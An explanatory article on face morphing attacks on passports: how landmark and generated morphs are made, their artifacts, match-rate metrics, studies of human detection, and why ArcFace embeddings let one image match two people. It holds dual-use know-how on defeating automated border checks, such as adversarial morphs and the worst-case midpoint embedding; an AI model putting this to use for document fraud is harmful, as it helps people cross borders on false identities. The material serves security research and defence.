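# Why face morphs with visible artifacts can fool face recognition systems while people notice them

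## What is a face morph, and which checks does it have to pass?

A face morph is a portrait that combines photographs of two people, called its contributors, closely enough that both of them match it. Image morphing dates from the 1980s, and for a long time its main users were film studios making special effects and psychologists studying how people perceive faces. It became a security matter once passports carried a digital portrait and software at border gates began comparing that portrait with the traveller, because two people can travel on one passport if its portrait is a morph.

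Blending two faces usually leaves flaws called artifacts, such as a second faint edge around the iris or a seam across the forehead. Some morphs with obvious artifacts still pass automated comparison with both contributors. This can happen partly because a passport photo goes through several checks, which do not all test for the same thing.

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) was the first paper to demonstrate the attack. Its abstract describes a criminal who sees an advertisement for cheap flights but would be arrested if they travelled on their own passport, so they call a good friend. Two commercial face recognition products accepted every morph in the 2014 test, according to figures collected in *An Overview of Recent Advances in Assessing and Mitigating the Face Morphing Attack* (Makrushin and Wolf, 2018).

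### From the passport office to the border gate

Suppose the good friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport and hands in a morph of the two of them. In many countries applicants bring their own photo, typically a print of 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres. The officer at the counter has to decide whether the picture is acceptable as a passport portrait and whether it shows the applicant. Nothing prompts the officer to think of a second person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) points out that a morph of two celebrities is easy to recognise as a morph, while a morph of two strangers looks like just another stranger. People are also poor at matching unfamiliar faces, even when no morph is involved.

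The office then scans the print, shrinks the image and compresses it. Makrushin and Wolf describe a benchmark that imitates the resulting file, which is 413 by 531 pixels and at most 15 kilobytes. Printing, scanning, shrinking and compression all remove fine detail, and some artifacts along with it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets passport standards. Its *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) requires the chip of an electronic passport to hold a facial image and the issuing state to secure the data with a digital signature. Border posts use the signature to check whether anyone has changed the data since the passport was issued. A passport issued with a morph is genuine and passes every integrity test, because the photo was morphed before the state signed the data.

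At the gate, a camera takes a new photo of the traveller, called the probe, and software compares it one-to-one with the image from the chip to decide whether both show the same person. Both the friend and the criminal can pass this check. ICAO recommends that passports last no more than ten years, so a successful morph may be useful for a decade, and the software must still match honest travellers who have aged by about that much.

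The same standard lets each receiving state choose its own software and acceptance rule. A morph therefore has to work against systems that its makers may never have had access to. Researchers call an attack white-box if the makers had access to the attacked network when they made the morph, and black-box if they had to rely on a different one.

A morph detector checks whether someone has altered the image, which neither the officer's decision nor the gate's comparison can settle. It is a separate classifier that examines the suspect image either alone or beside a trusted live photo. In 2018 Makrushin and Wolf found no mechanism for detecting morphs in the passport application procedures of many countries, including the United States, India, France and Germany. Detectors have improved since, but at a 2026 workshop Mei Ngan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was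 still suggesting that agencies try the best ones "behind the scenes" and investigate flagged cases afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. Ngan and Grother write that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

### How the flaws get in

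The older way to make a morph starts from landmarks, which are matching points such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the mouth. Software (or a patient person) marks them in both photos. The program then warps the two images until the points coincide, and blends the colours pixel by pixel. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, write the blend as a weighted average, which in simplified form is

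$$M(p) = (1-\alpha)\,A(p) + \alpha\,B(p)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two warped photos, $p$ is a pixel position and $\alpha$ is the share of the second contributor. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the morph is 70% one person and 30% the other. The result is a landmark-based morph. Often the program finally sets the blended face into the hair and background of one contributor's original photo.

Most of the typical flaws come from averaging the two faces. The average looks like a face where the two line up, but elsewhere both outlines show at partial strength, an effect called ghosting. Ghosting is common at the iris because automatic landmark finders mark the corners of the eye but usually put no points on the iris itself. *Towards Better Morphed Face Images without Ghosting Artifacts* (Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert, 2023) describes the same problem at the nostrils, whose upper edge the standard software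 does not mark, and in the small reflections of light in the eyes.

A generated morph is made with a neural network trained to produce portraits. The network represents each contributor as a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists and has the network draw a new face from the result. The two photos are never overlaid, so the morph doesn't have the usual ghosts, but it has other oddities, such as irises and pupils of unusual shape. Some methods then adjust the image, or the numbers behind it, until it scores as similar to both contributors on a recognition network. A morph optimised for that score is called an adversarial morph.

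The table draws on Ferrara and Franco, on Seibold and colleagues, on Ngan and Grother, and on a 2019 survey by Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*.

| Artifact | Where it tends to appear | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost edge or double reflection | Iris, nostrils, eyebrows, lips, chin | Structures that do not quite line up before blending |
| Shadow-like, half-transparent areas | Hair, ears, neck, clothes, background; also beards, glasses and jewellery | Few or no landmarks there, or features that only one contributor has |
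| Seam | Forehead | Blended face and surrounding skin differ in colour or lighting |
| Blur and low contrast | Whole face, most visible in skin texture | Averaging of positions and colours |
| Colour blotches and unnatural gradients | Skin | Differences between the source photos, poor interpolation |
| Grain | Smooth skin and plain background | Scanning, or optimisation that changes pixels directly |
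| Misshapen or missing features | Pupils and irises above all | Errors of a generating network |

Someone with practice can remove many of these artifacts by hand. Ferrara and Franco judge that fully automatic tools usually leave enough of them that an officer at the counter would probably reject the photo. The same morph could still pass the face recognition check at an automated gate.

### Scores, thresholds and match rates

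The gate's recognition system preprocesses each photo by finding the face, aligning, cropping and resizing it, and scaling the pixel values. A recognition network then turns each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The system computes a similarity score from the angle or distance between the two embeddings. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the system declares that the two photos show the same person.

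Scherhag and colleagues give an example in their survey, using a commercial face recognition product with a match threshold of 0.5. Photos of the two contributors scored 0.03 against each other, so the software easily told them apart. Four photos of the same two people scored 0.75, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.94 against the morph, all clear matches.

The false match rate (FMR) shows how strict a threshold is. It is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and is sometimes called the false acceptance rate. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends an FMR of 0.1% for automated gates, or one wrong acceptance in a thousand, and that the gates wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. The FMR is measured on pairs of photos of different real people, like the pair that scored 0.03. A morph contains part of the face of the person standing at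 the gate, so the 0.1% is not a limit on how often a morph gets through.

Raising the threshold would stop more morphs, but it would also reject more genuine comparisons. In one result that Makrushin and Wolf collected, a product accepted only 33% of morph comparisons but also rejected 77% of genuine ones.

To measure the danger itself, Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, proposed the morph match rate. Its full name is Mated Morph Presentation Match Rate, hence the abbreviation MMPMR. A morph counts as a success only if it scores above the threshold against every contributor, so all that matters is its lowest score:

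$$\text{MMPMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of morphs whose lowest score exceeds } \tau}{\text{number of morphs}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold. Take five invented morphs and a threshold of 0.5.

| Morph | Score, first contributor | Score, second contributor | Lowest score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Yes |
| B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.44 | No |
| C | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Yes |
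| D | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Yes |
| E | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.39 | No |

Three of the five morphs succeed, so the morph match rate is 60%. Counting each comparison separately would give seven out of ten, or 70%, because morph B's close match to one contributor would count. The morph match rate leaves that match out because a passport photo that matches only one person is no use to the other.

The probes should be different photos from the ones used to make the morph, because otherwise the test leaves out the natural variation between two pictures of the same face. When there are several probes per person, studies count successes differently, so rates from different papers are not always comparable. One method takes each contributor's best attempt. Another multiplies the two contributors' shares of accepted attempts. If the system accepts one contributor in 8 attempts out of 10 and the other in 5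 out of 10, the second method counts the morph as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a success, while the first counts it as a full success.

With that caution, the measured rates are high. Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial products at the thresholds their makers gave for a false match rate of 0.1%. The average morph match rate was 95% on a set of 80 morphs with hand-placed landmarks and manual retouching. It was 55% on a harder set of 2,045 morphs, with probes taken under conditions like those at a real gate. Printing and scanning hide many artifacts from the officer but made little difference to the software. For one set of 100 morphs, the average rate went from 62.7% to 61.0%. General improvements in face recognition have not solved the problem. Biometric Update reports that Ngan's 2026 figures for leading developers showed far fewer missed matches than seven years earlier, but little or no progress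 in resisting morphs.

### Three kinds of quality

Makrushin and Wolf distinguish three ways in which a morph can be good. Visual quality means that a person finds no flaws in the image and sees a resemblance to the contributors. Biometric quality means that a recognition system matches the image to both contributors. Forensic quality means that the image contains no traces of manipulation, including statistical ones that people cannot see.

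A morph can have one of these without the others. One weighted heavily towards the accomplice may look faultless at the counter and then fail to match the criminal. In the set of 2,045 morphs, all cleaned up automatically or by hand, the average match rate was 80% for even blends and 32% for blends of 70 to 30.

A morph that looks clean can still contain traces that software detects. Seibold and colleagues devised an automatic method that prevents ghost edges, then tested the resulting morphs on detectors trained only on ordinary morphs. On a test set drawn from many different photo collections, one detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where it misses morphs as often as it raises false alarms) rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, so it still caught nearly all the morphs. The morphs still matched both contributors, which means the ghost edges had not produced the match. A morph can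 also have visible flaws but lack the statistical traces of blending, because printing and scanning can erase those traces, while a flaw as coarse as a doubled ear would presumably survive.

The remaining case is a morph with biometric quality but not visual quality. Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues printed an example in their 2017 paper. They made a careful morph and a careless one from the same two people. The careless one was full of artifacts that they thought human observers or common pattern recognition software could easily detect, but the recognition system verified both morphs against both contributors. This example shows that a visibly flawed morph can pass, but not how often this happens. *Humans Vs. Algorithms*, which describes a simulated border control, treats it as an open question whether automatic morphs with evident flaws can fool examiners and software as professional ones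 do.

The definition of biometric quality does not rule out a morph with visible flaws. The threshold applies to a similarity score, so a doubled iris or a seam affects the result only by lowering that score. The question is why flaws that people can see lower it so little.

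## How reliably do people notice the flaws in a morph?

A person checking a passport photo has to judge whether somebody has altered the picture and whether it shows the person at the desk. Some experiments on morphs test the first judgement and others test the second, so their results make little sense unless the reader keeps the two apart.

They also need a fair way of counting. A viewer who calls every photo a morph will catch every morph, and will accuse every honest applicant too. Psychologists therefore combine the hit rate $H$ (the share of morphs that the viewer calls morphs) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of genuine photos that the viewer calls morphs) into one measure of sensitivity:

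$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A viewer who guesses has a $d'$ of 0, no matter how often they say yes. For a viewer who favors neither answer, a $d'$ of 1 means about 69% correct answers and a $d'$ of 2 means about 84%.

### When the flaws are left in

The simulated border control in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* (2019) comes closest to testing how people respond to visible artifacts. Andrey Makrushin, Tom Neubert and Jana Dittmann generated the morphs automatically and deliberately left them unretouched, and their quality varied. The researchers showed the morphs in an online questionnaire, which 477 people had completed by August 2018. They kept the answers of the 282 who knew nobody in the photos. Only 49 of those 282 said they already knew something about morphing.

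All participants first saw a short tutorial that showed one morph with ghosting in the hair, eyes and clothes, and another with a "swimming cap" effect, a seam across the forehead. They then judged each of 15 photos on its own, 10 of which were morphs.

Participants caught 84.59% of the morphs and correctly accepted between 82% and 84% of the genuine photos, which gives a $d'$ of roughly 2. People who knew about morphing did somewhat better than the rest (88.78% against 83.70%), but both groups scored 67% on one difficult morph. When asked afterwards which parts of the face had informed their decision, successful viewers most often named the eyes, followed by the forehead and temples. Few mentioned hair, clothes or background, although ghosting is common there.

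People can notice the flaws, but perhaps not reliably enough to be useful at a passport counter, where nearly all the photos are presumably genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that one photo in a batch of 1,000 is a morph. An officer as good as these viewers would have an 85% chance of catching it and would wrongly suspect about 175 honest applicants.

The second part of the questionnaire simulated a border gate. Participants saw a passport photo next to a short video of a traveller walking up to the desk, and decided whether to let the traveller through. Nine of the 15 trials used a morph. Participants rejected 65.35% of the morphs, letting through about one in three, and also turned away 23% of the honest travellers. Those who already knew about morphing rejected morphs only slightly more often than those who didn't (67.57% against 64.88%).

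Both the task and the images changed between the two parts, so the drop from 85% to 65% doesn't by itself show how much harder it is to match a face than to look for flaws. The researchers conclude that matching is significantly more prone to error, and they are probably right. But all but one of the photos in the first part had between 2.8 and 6.4 megapixels, 13 to 29 times as many pixels as the photos in the second part, which were only as large as the image on a passport chip. The video was smaller still, at 320 by 240 pixels. Participants in the second part could also reject a morph because they saw a seam, without comparing the faces, so the 65% reflects both skills and the rate for matching alone may well be lower.

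### The same photos, judged by software

The researchers also ran the 15 matching trials through two recognition systems, one from Dlib, a free programming library, and the other Luxand FaceSDK, a commercial product. The table uses the researchers' conversion of Dlib's distances into similarity scores, so that a higher threshold is stricter for both systems.

| Judge | Morph trials rejected | Genuine trials accepted |
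|---|---|---|
| Participants, on average | 65% | 77% |
| Dlib, recommended threshold (0.4) | 3 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Luxand, recommended threshold (0.999) | 9 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Dlib, best threshold for these trials (about 0.49) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Luxand, best threshold for these trials (0.9335) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |

At the recommended threshold, Dlib accepted six of the nine morphs. Luxand avoided this only by also rejecting half of the honest travellers. Overall accuracy differed little at these settings: averaging the results for morphs and honest travellers gives 67% for Dlib, 75% for Luxand and 71% for the participants.

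The researchers nevertheless concluded that algorithms with properly set thresholds beat people at both tasks, and that border guards need software to help them. For matching, though, this conclusion depends on the last two rows of the table, which use the thresholds that happened to separate these particular trials. An operator has to choose a threshold before the travellers arrive. Luxand's best value is also too loose for a border agency to use. It is looser than the 0.99 that its maker gives for a false match rate of 1%, and that rate is already ten times what Frontex recommends for automated gates.

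The sample also had only nine morphs. A system that let through one morph in four would still reject all nine about 7% of the time. The researchers write that the algorithms' error rates are not reliable and that nobody should generalise from them.

Software did better at the first task, spotting the alteration. The researchers tested two morph detectors on the 15 single photos. One counts corners and edges, which blending tends to smooth away. At its best setting it detected nine of the ten morphs without a false alarm, but at its recommended setting it also misclassified four of the five genuine photos as morphs. The other, a neural network, classified all 15 correctly at its ordinary setting. Evidently a program can detect the flaws if it has been trained to look for them. Dlib's recognition network performs a different task, and it accepted most of the morphs in the matching trials.

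### Why a doubled iris stands out and a wrong face does not

People tend to think they are good at recognizing faces, and they are when the faces belong to friends. Over the years, a person sees a friend in different lighting and moods and with different haircuts, and learns which differences between two pictures matter. With a stranger, the viewer has only the two pictures and has to guess whether a narrower nose in one of them comes from a different person or a different lens.

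*Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) reviews research on how well people match faces. Comparing a live person with a photo is as hard as comparing two photos. Matching gets harder as the photo gets older, which is a problem for a document that may be ten years old. Practice on the job does not seem to help, since a group of working passport officers did no better than untrained students.

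In *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019), 47 students approached strangers on a university campus, held out a laminated passport-size photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each of the 1,410 strangers saw one picture, and the photos were only a few weeks old. The strangers accepted 49% of the morphs. They also rejected 17% of the true photos and accepted 16% of the photos of a similar-looking person.

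People can spot an artifact without knowing the person, because they can compare the morph with every face they have ever seen. In all of those faces the iris had one edge, so a doubled edge looks wrong. It is also easy to see, because the iris's dark colour against the white of the eye is among the sharpest contrasts in the face, and people tend to look there first. A seam stands out as a long line across skin that is normally smooth. A blended nose has no such visible flaw. The average of two noses is usually a plausible nose, and a viewer who has met neither contributor cannot tell that it belongs to nobody.

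Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2020) came close to isolating the matching task in *Can We Detect Face Morphing to Prevent Identity Theft?*. They blended photos of different people who looked alike, as usual, and also blended pairs of photos of the same person, then retouched all the results by hand. Participants saw an original photo beside a blend and said whether the two showed the same person. Signs of blending were little help because every trial contained a blend. The 100 participants had a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.68 and a strong bias towards answering "same". When the researchers directed attention to the eyes, nose and mouth and gave feedback after each trial, this bias almost disappeared, but sensitivity did not improve (0.58).

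Robertson and colleagues varied the mixture instead. They showed 28 students a photo of a "traveller" next to a passport containing a true match, a different person or a morph, and did not mention morphing. The students accepted blends with 70% of the traveller's face about as often as real photos of the traveller. Acceptance fell clearly at an even blend and again at 30%. (With familiar faces, people tend to see a blend as one person or the other, with a sharp boundary in between. Strangers' faces seem to produce such a boundary only after viewers have learned to tell the two people apart.)

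In a second experiment with the same photos, Robertson and colleagues warned participants about morphs, and these participants detected equal blends of the two faces most often. This creates a trade-off for a fraudster, because an equal blend gives both contributors a fair chance of matching but also has the strongest ghosts.

The warned viewers also varied widely. The best of the 42 spotted every even blend and the worst only 14% of them, and some who made no mistakes with ordinary photos were very poor at noticing morphs. The correlation between matching ordinary photos and noticing morphs was weak and not statistically significant ($r = 0.28$). It was stronger for the ability to tell that two photos show different people ($r = 0.36$), but each viewer saw only seven such pairs. Noticing morphs and matching unfamiliar faces seem to be partly separate abilities, so an agency that recruits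 staff on a face-matching test alone may hire people who miss morphs.

### Do professionals do better?

In 2016 Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni asked 44 border guards and 543 laypeople to match photos against 80 morphs. *Humans Vs. Algorithms* reports that the guards accepted 74.92% of the morph trials and the laypeople 57.55%. The guards also accepted slightly more of the genuine pairs (91.67% against 87.76%), so part of the difference is that they said yes more readily. But they were, if anything, a little worse at telling genuine pairs from morphs, since converting the averages gives a $d'$ of about 0.7 for the guards and 1.0 for the laypeople.

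Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann consider those acceptance rates too pessimistic. The photos used for matching were very similar to the ones inside the morphs, with the same pose and lighting. They also had less detail than proper passport portraits, which made ghosting harder to see. Both factors would have made the task harder for guards and laypeople alike, so they do not explain why the guards did no better.

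Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, reported in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*. Their observers were mostly government employees from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport and visa case handlers, document examiners and face comparison specialists. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes the study as the largest of its kind.

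In one test, 469 professionals saw a suspect photo beside a trusted one from a border gate and judged whether the suspect photo was a morph. In the other test, 410 of them saw only the suspect photo. They could zoom in, take breaks and spend as long as they liked. Accuracy is the average of the scores on morphs and on genuine photos, so guessing gives 50%.

| Group | With a trusted photo | Suspect photo alone |
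|---|---|---|
| All professionals | 64.10% | 58.98% |
| Face comparison experts | 72.56% | 64.63% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.64% | 62.56% |
| Case handlers | 63.45% | 56.65% |
| Students | 56.91% | not tested |

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. When professionals had a trusted photo for comparison, they scored between 19.75% and 99.50%, and 12 of the 44 face comparison experts exceeded 90%. With only the suspect photo, nobody scored above 85%. The length of an observer's training in comparing faces made no significant difference to scores on the test with the trusted photo. This is not very surprising, because Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for spotting morphs, which is usually taught as one part of a course on something else.

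In the published results, border guards and the group labelled "other" have identical scores in both tests (64.66% and 55.17%), which looks like a copying error. The low overall averages do not depend on those scores. Retouching alone cannot explain the low averages either, because the image set included unretouched morphs as well as ones that two specialists had retouched by hand.

Natural talent helps more than job title or years of service. Super-recognisers are people with exceptional ability to remember and match faces, and some police forces recruit them for it. In *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated*, Busch, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested 89 super-recognisers and 92 people with typical ability. Each participant saw 60 pairs of photos, one trusted and one suspect, for 15 seconds a pair. Half the suspect photos were manipulated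 in one version of the task and a quarter in the other. Both groups did better than chance, and the super-recognisers did better than the typical group.

The full paper, *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), rules out the possibility that super-recognisers had merely traded speed for accuracy. Differences in face-identification ability, self-rated ability and response time together accounted for over 20% of the variation in sensitivity. This does not quite contradict the weak correlation from 2017, because the participants had a trusted photo to compare with, so being good at faces could help them directly. Also, at most half of the manipulated pictures were morphs, and the rest were retouched portraits and face swaps.

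Flack (2023), in *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect*, found that people also detected morphs better when they worked in pairs, and that the weaker partner kept the benefit when working alone again. Frøy Løvåsdal, an adviser at Norway's National Police Directorate and one of the researchers on the Godage study, told the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) that really good morphs are almost impossible to detect, but that participants got better just by taking part in the experiments.

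### When people do notice

People generally notice the flaws in a morph when they know the photo might be a morph, have a large image and some time to study it, and nobody has cleaned up the morph. When any one of these conditions is missing, people have done badly in some experiments, though the evidence about limited time is thin.

People accept far fewer morphs after a few minutes of instruction about them. In the first experiment by Robertson and colleagues, 28 unwarned students accepted 68% of the even blends as genuine matches, although nobody had retouched the ghost outlines. In the second experiment, the researchers explained morphing to new participants, told them to look for "the ghost outline of another face", and added a third answer, "morph". Acceptance fell to 21%, still above the 8% for photos of a completely different person.

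The comparison doesn't show whether the first group noticed the flaws. They had to answer "match" or "mismatch", and someone who spotted ghosting but thought the face looked right could reasonably have pressed "match". The researchers raise this possibility.

In the campus experiment, Kramer and colleagues had the students ask a follow-up question before anyone mentioned morphs: was there any reason not to accept this as an ID photo? Of the 470 people looking at a morph, 15 mentioned computer manipulation and another 14 thought the face or hairline looked odd. These morphs were retouched, so there was less to notice than in the 2017 photos, but still only 6% of people raised either concern.

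The students then handed over a sheet explaining morphs and how to recognise them, and asked again. This time, 64% of people holding a morph identified it as one, but 36% of those holding a true photo of the student in front of them and 44% of those holding a photo of the lookalike also said theirs was a morph. The sheet had made people more suspicious of all the photos, and their sensitivity was modest ($d'$ = 0.73).

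Even people who have been warned about morphs are limited by the size of the image. A human iris is about 12 millimetres wide, but less than two on a 35 by 45 millimetre passport photo, so a doubled edge measures only tenths of a millimetre. Two years before their border control experiment, Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann printed 23 morphs and 7 genuine portraits at this size for *Automatic Generation and Detection of Visually Faultless Facial Morphs* and asked 42 people to sort them while thinking aloud.

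The participants were right 55.62% of the time, missing 44.6% of the morphs and mistaking 43.64% of the genuine photos for morphs. Only nine of the 42 judged more than two thirds of the pictures correctly. Six of those nine had mentioned blur in the face, and five had mentioned a slight difference in colour between the face and forehead. The small size of the pictures can't explain the whole result, because the researchers had picked morphs that looked good and had set each blended face into an original photo, which avoids ghosting in the hair and clothes. But the cues that helped suggest that size may have played a part, since blur and a change of colour cover a wide area and can survive on a small print, where the fine doubling in the eyes may be lost.

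Enlarging a small file does not restore the detail either. In the Godage study, professionals who judged each suspect photo on its own could fill the screen with it, but the file was again no larger than the one on a passport chip. They averaged 59%. Their average was almost the same for printed and scanned photos (58.78%) as for digital ones (59.18%).

Less is known about how hurrying affects accuracy, because none of these experiments gave different viewers different amounts of time with the same photos. Viewers in the 2019 questionnaire took an average of 13.4 seconds to judge a photo on its own and 16.7 seconds to match one to a video, and the super-recogniser study allowed 15 seconds. The professionals in the Godage study had unlimited time and still made errors.

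The quality of the morph makes the largest difference, as two studies with nearly the same procedure show. In 2018, Robertson and others asked people to pick the morphs out of sets of ten faces. According to Kramer and colleagues' summary of the results, one group began with a $d'$ of 0.56 and the other with 0.96. Both groups rose above 2.3 after a screen of tips told them to look for a ghostly outline and for another person's hair across the forehead. The group that had also practised with feedback reached 2.69.

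Kramer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with morphs they had retouched in Photoshop. They wrote new tips about smooth skin and irregular hair texture, since the old tips described flaws the retouching had removed. Neither the tips nor practice improved performance. In the practice task, which showed one morph beside one genuine face, participants chose correctly 89% of the time in the 2018 experiment but only 51% of the time with the retouched morphs, which is about chance.

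This table compares experiments that showed people one photo at a time. The first two values of $d'$ are approximate because they were calculated from average hit and false alarm rates.

| Experiment | Morphs | Guidance | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humans Vs. Algorithms* | Unretouched, nearly all in high resolution | Tutorial with examples | about 2.0 |
| Makrushin and colleagues | Chosen for clean looks, passport-size prints | None reported | about 0.3 |
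| Kramer and colleagues | Retouched by hand, passport size | None | 0.22 |
| Kramer and colleagues | The same | Screen of tips | 0.38 |
| Nightingale and colleagues | Retouched by hand | None | 0.21 |
| Nightingale and colleagues | The same | Artifacts to look for, and feedback | 0.53 |

Nightingale and colleagues got some improvement with retouched morphs, and so did Flack's pairs with theirs. Kramer and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding from their own results that no training method would enable people to detect good morphs now or in the near future. But the improvement in the table is only from about 54% correct to about 60%, which is still too low for passport checks. Good morphs still contain usable traces. A simple statistical classifier that Kramer and colleagues trained on the pixel values of 172 images labelled 68% of new ones correctly, more than their human viewers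 did.

All these morphs came from blending photographs. The evidence on generated morphs is sparser and mixed. Godage and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zhang and others in which 42 inexperienced and 14 experienced viewers judged morphs from five different methods. The inexperienced viewers were right 79% of the time and the experienced ones 97%. Landmark-based morphs were harder to detect than those from a generative adversarial network, one type of portrait-generating network. Generators have improved much since 2021, so landmark-based morphs may no longer be the harder ones to detect.

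One hint comes from faces that a network has invented, with no contributors. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on faces from a generator called StyleGAN3. Without training, typical viewers identified only 31% of the fakes and super-recognisers 41%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. A different set of super-recognisers reached 64% after a brief lesson on the errors such networks make. A morph, unlike an invented face, has to resemble two particular people, which may force a generator into more visible mistakes. If it does not, looking for a doubled iris will not help viewers spot these morphs.

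## Why can one image match two different people?

One photo can match two people if a recognition system rates it as similar enough to each of them, and the standard for "similar enough" is loose.

### How a network learns to tell people apart

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) described a training method that researchers still use widely. The network takes a face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels and turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the program scales to a length of 1. Every embedding is then a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two points, which is 1 when the points coincide and 0 when the angle is 90 degrees.

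One of the training sets held 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. Each of these people gets a centre, a point on the sphere that training adjusts along with the network. For each photo, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{r\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{r\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the photo and its own person's centre, $\theta_j$ is the angle between the photo and the centre of another person $j$, and $r$ is a fixed scale factor of 64. Reducing $L$ moves the photo towards its own person's centre and away from the other people's centres.

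The new part of the formula was the margin $m$, which Deng and colleagues set at 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Suppose a photo is 40° from its own centre and 65° from the nearest other centre. Without the margin, $L$ would be practically zero and training would leave the photo where it is. With the margin, the formula counts the 40° as 69°, as if the photo were closer to the wrong person's centre, so training keeps pulling it toward its own.

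In a comparison on a smaller training set of about 10,000 people, adding the margin reduced the average angle between a photo and the middle of its own person's photos from 50.5° to 38.5°. It also increased the average angle between one person and the nearest other person from 59.2° to 65.8°. The centres are not needed after training, because the network alone can embed people it has never processed before.

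A point halfway between a person and their nearest neighbour would be about 33° from both, which is closer than the average genuine photo in that training set. On a separate set of test photos, the halfway point was slightly farther away than the average genuine photo, at 33° compared with 28°. Nothing in the formula keeps images out of that halfway region. Each training photo is labelled with one person's name, so training never includes a face that belongs to two people.

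### Why the threshold has to be loose

Two photos of the same person never give quite the same embedding, because light, pose, expression and age all change it. Deng and colleagues measured the effects of age and pose. Their best network was right on 99.82% of pairs in a standard test, but on 95.45% when the two photos were further apart in age and on 92.08% when they differed more in pose. Both changes widened the angles between embeddings of the same person and shifted the best threshold. A system therefore has to tolerate some difference between photos, and *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) identifies this tolerance as what morphs exploit.

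The threshold comes from comparing photos of different people. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) gives the rule: the threshold is the $\alpha N$-th highest of $N$ scores from such pairs, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false match rate. Ferrara and colleagues used 19,944 pairs and a rate of 0.1%, so the 20 or so highest-scoring pairs determined each network's threshold.

*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) estimates that one 100-layer ArcFace network has a false match rate of 0.1% at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.198. At that threshold, the system accepts two photos as the same person even if the angle between their embeddings is nearly 79°, which is close to a right angle. However, two random directions in 512 dimensions are usually even closer to a right angle. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, so 0.198 is an unusually high score for two strangers.

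A system can therefore accept a very wide region around each person and still rarely confuse two real people. But regions that wide overlap, and an image in the overlap matches both people.

### The best possible morph

How well could a morph match in principle? Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the two source photos, each of length 1, and let $s = a \cdot b$ be their similarity. As in the morph match rate, only the lower of the morph's two scores matters. For any embedding $z$ of length 1,

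$$\min(z\cdot a,\; z\cdot b) \;\le\; \frac{z\cdot a + z\cdot b}{2} \;=\; \frac{z\cdot(a+b)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert a+b\rVert}{2} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

The first inequality holds because the lower of two numbers cannot exceed their average. The second holds because $z\cdot(a+b)$ is largest when $z$ points in the same direction as $a+b$. The last step uses $\lVert a+b\rVert^2 = 2+2s$. Exactly one embedding reaches the limit, the sum of the two embeddings scaled back to length 1:

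$$z^* = \frac{a+b}{\lVert a+b\rVert}$$

*Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) uses the term "worst-case embedding" for the midpoint of the arc between the two contributors' embeddings. "Worst" here means worst for the operator of the face recognition gate.

If the embeddings of two people's photos have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the angle between them is 84°. The midpoint is 42° from each, so it has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$ to both.

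At the gate, the system compares the morph with a new probe $p$ instead. Suppose the probe scores 0.7 against its owner's source photo and 0.1 against the other contributor's. Its score against the midpoint is

$$z^*\cdot p = \frac{a\cdot p + b\cdot p}{\sqrt{2(1+s)}} = \frac{0.7 + 0.1}{\sqrt{2.2}} \approx 0.54$$

This score is lower than the 0.7 an unmorphed passport photo would have scored, but far above the threshold of 0.198. If the other contributor's probe scores similarly, the system accepts both people. The two people don't need to look alike, because the score would still be $0.7/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.49$ if both of the 0.1 similarities were zero.

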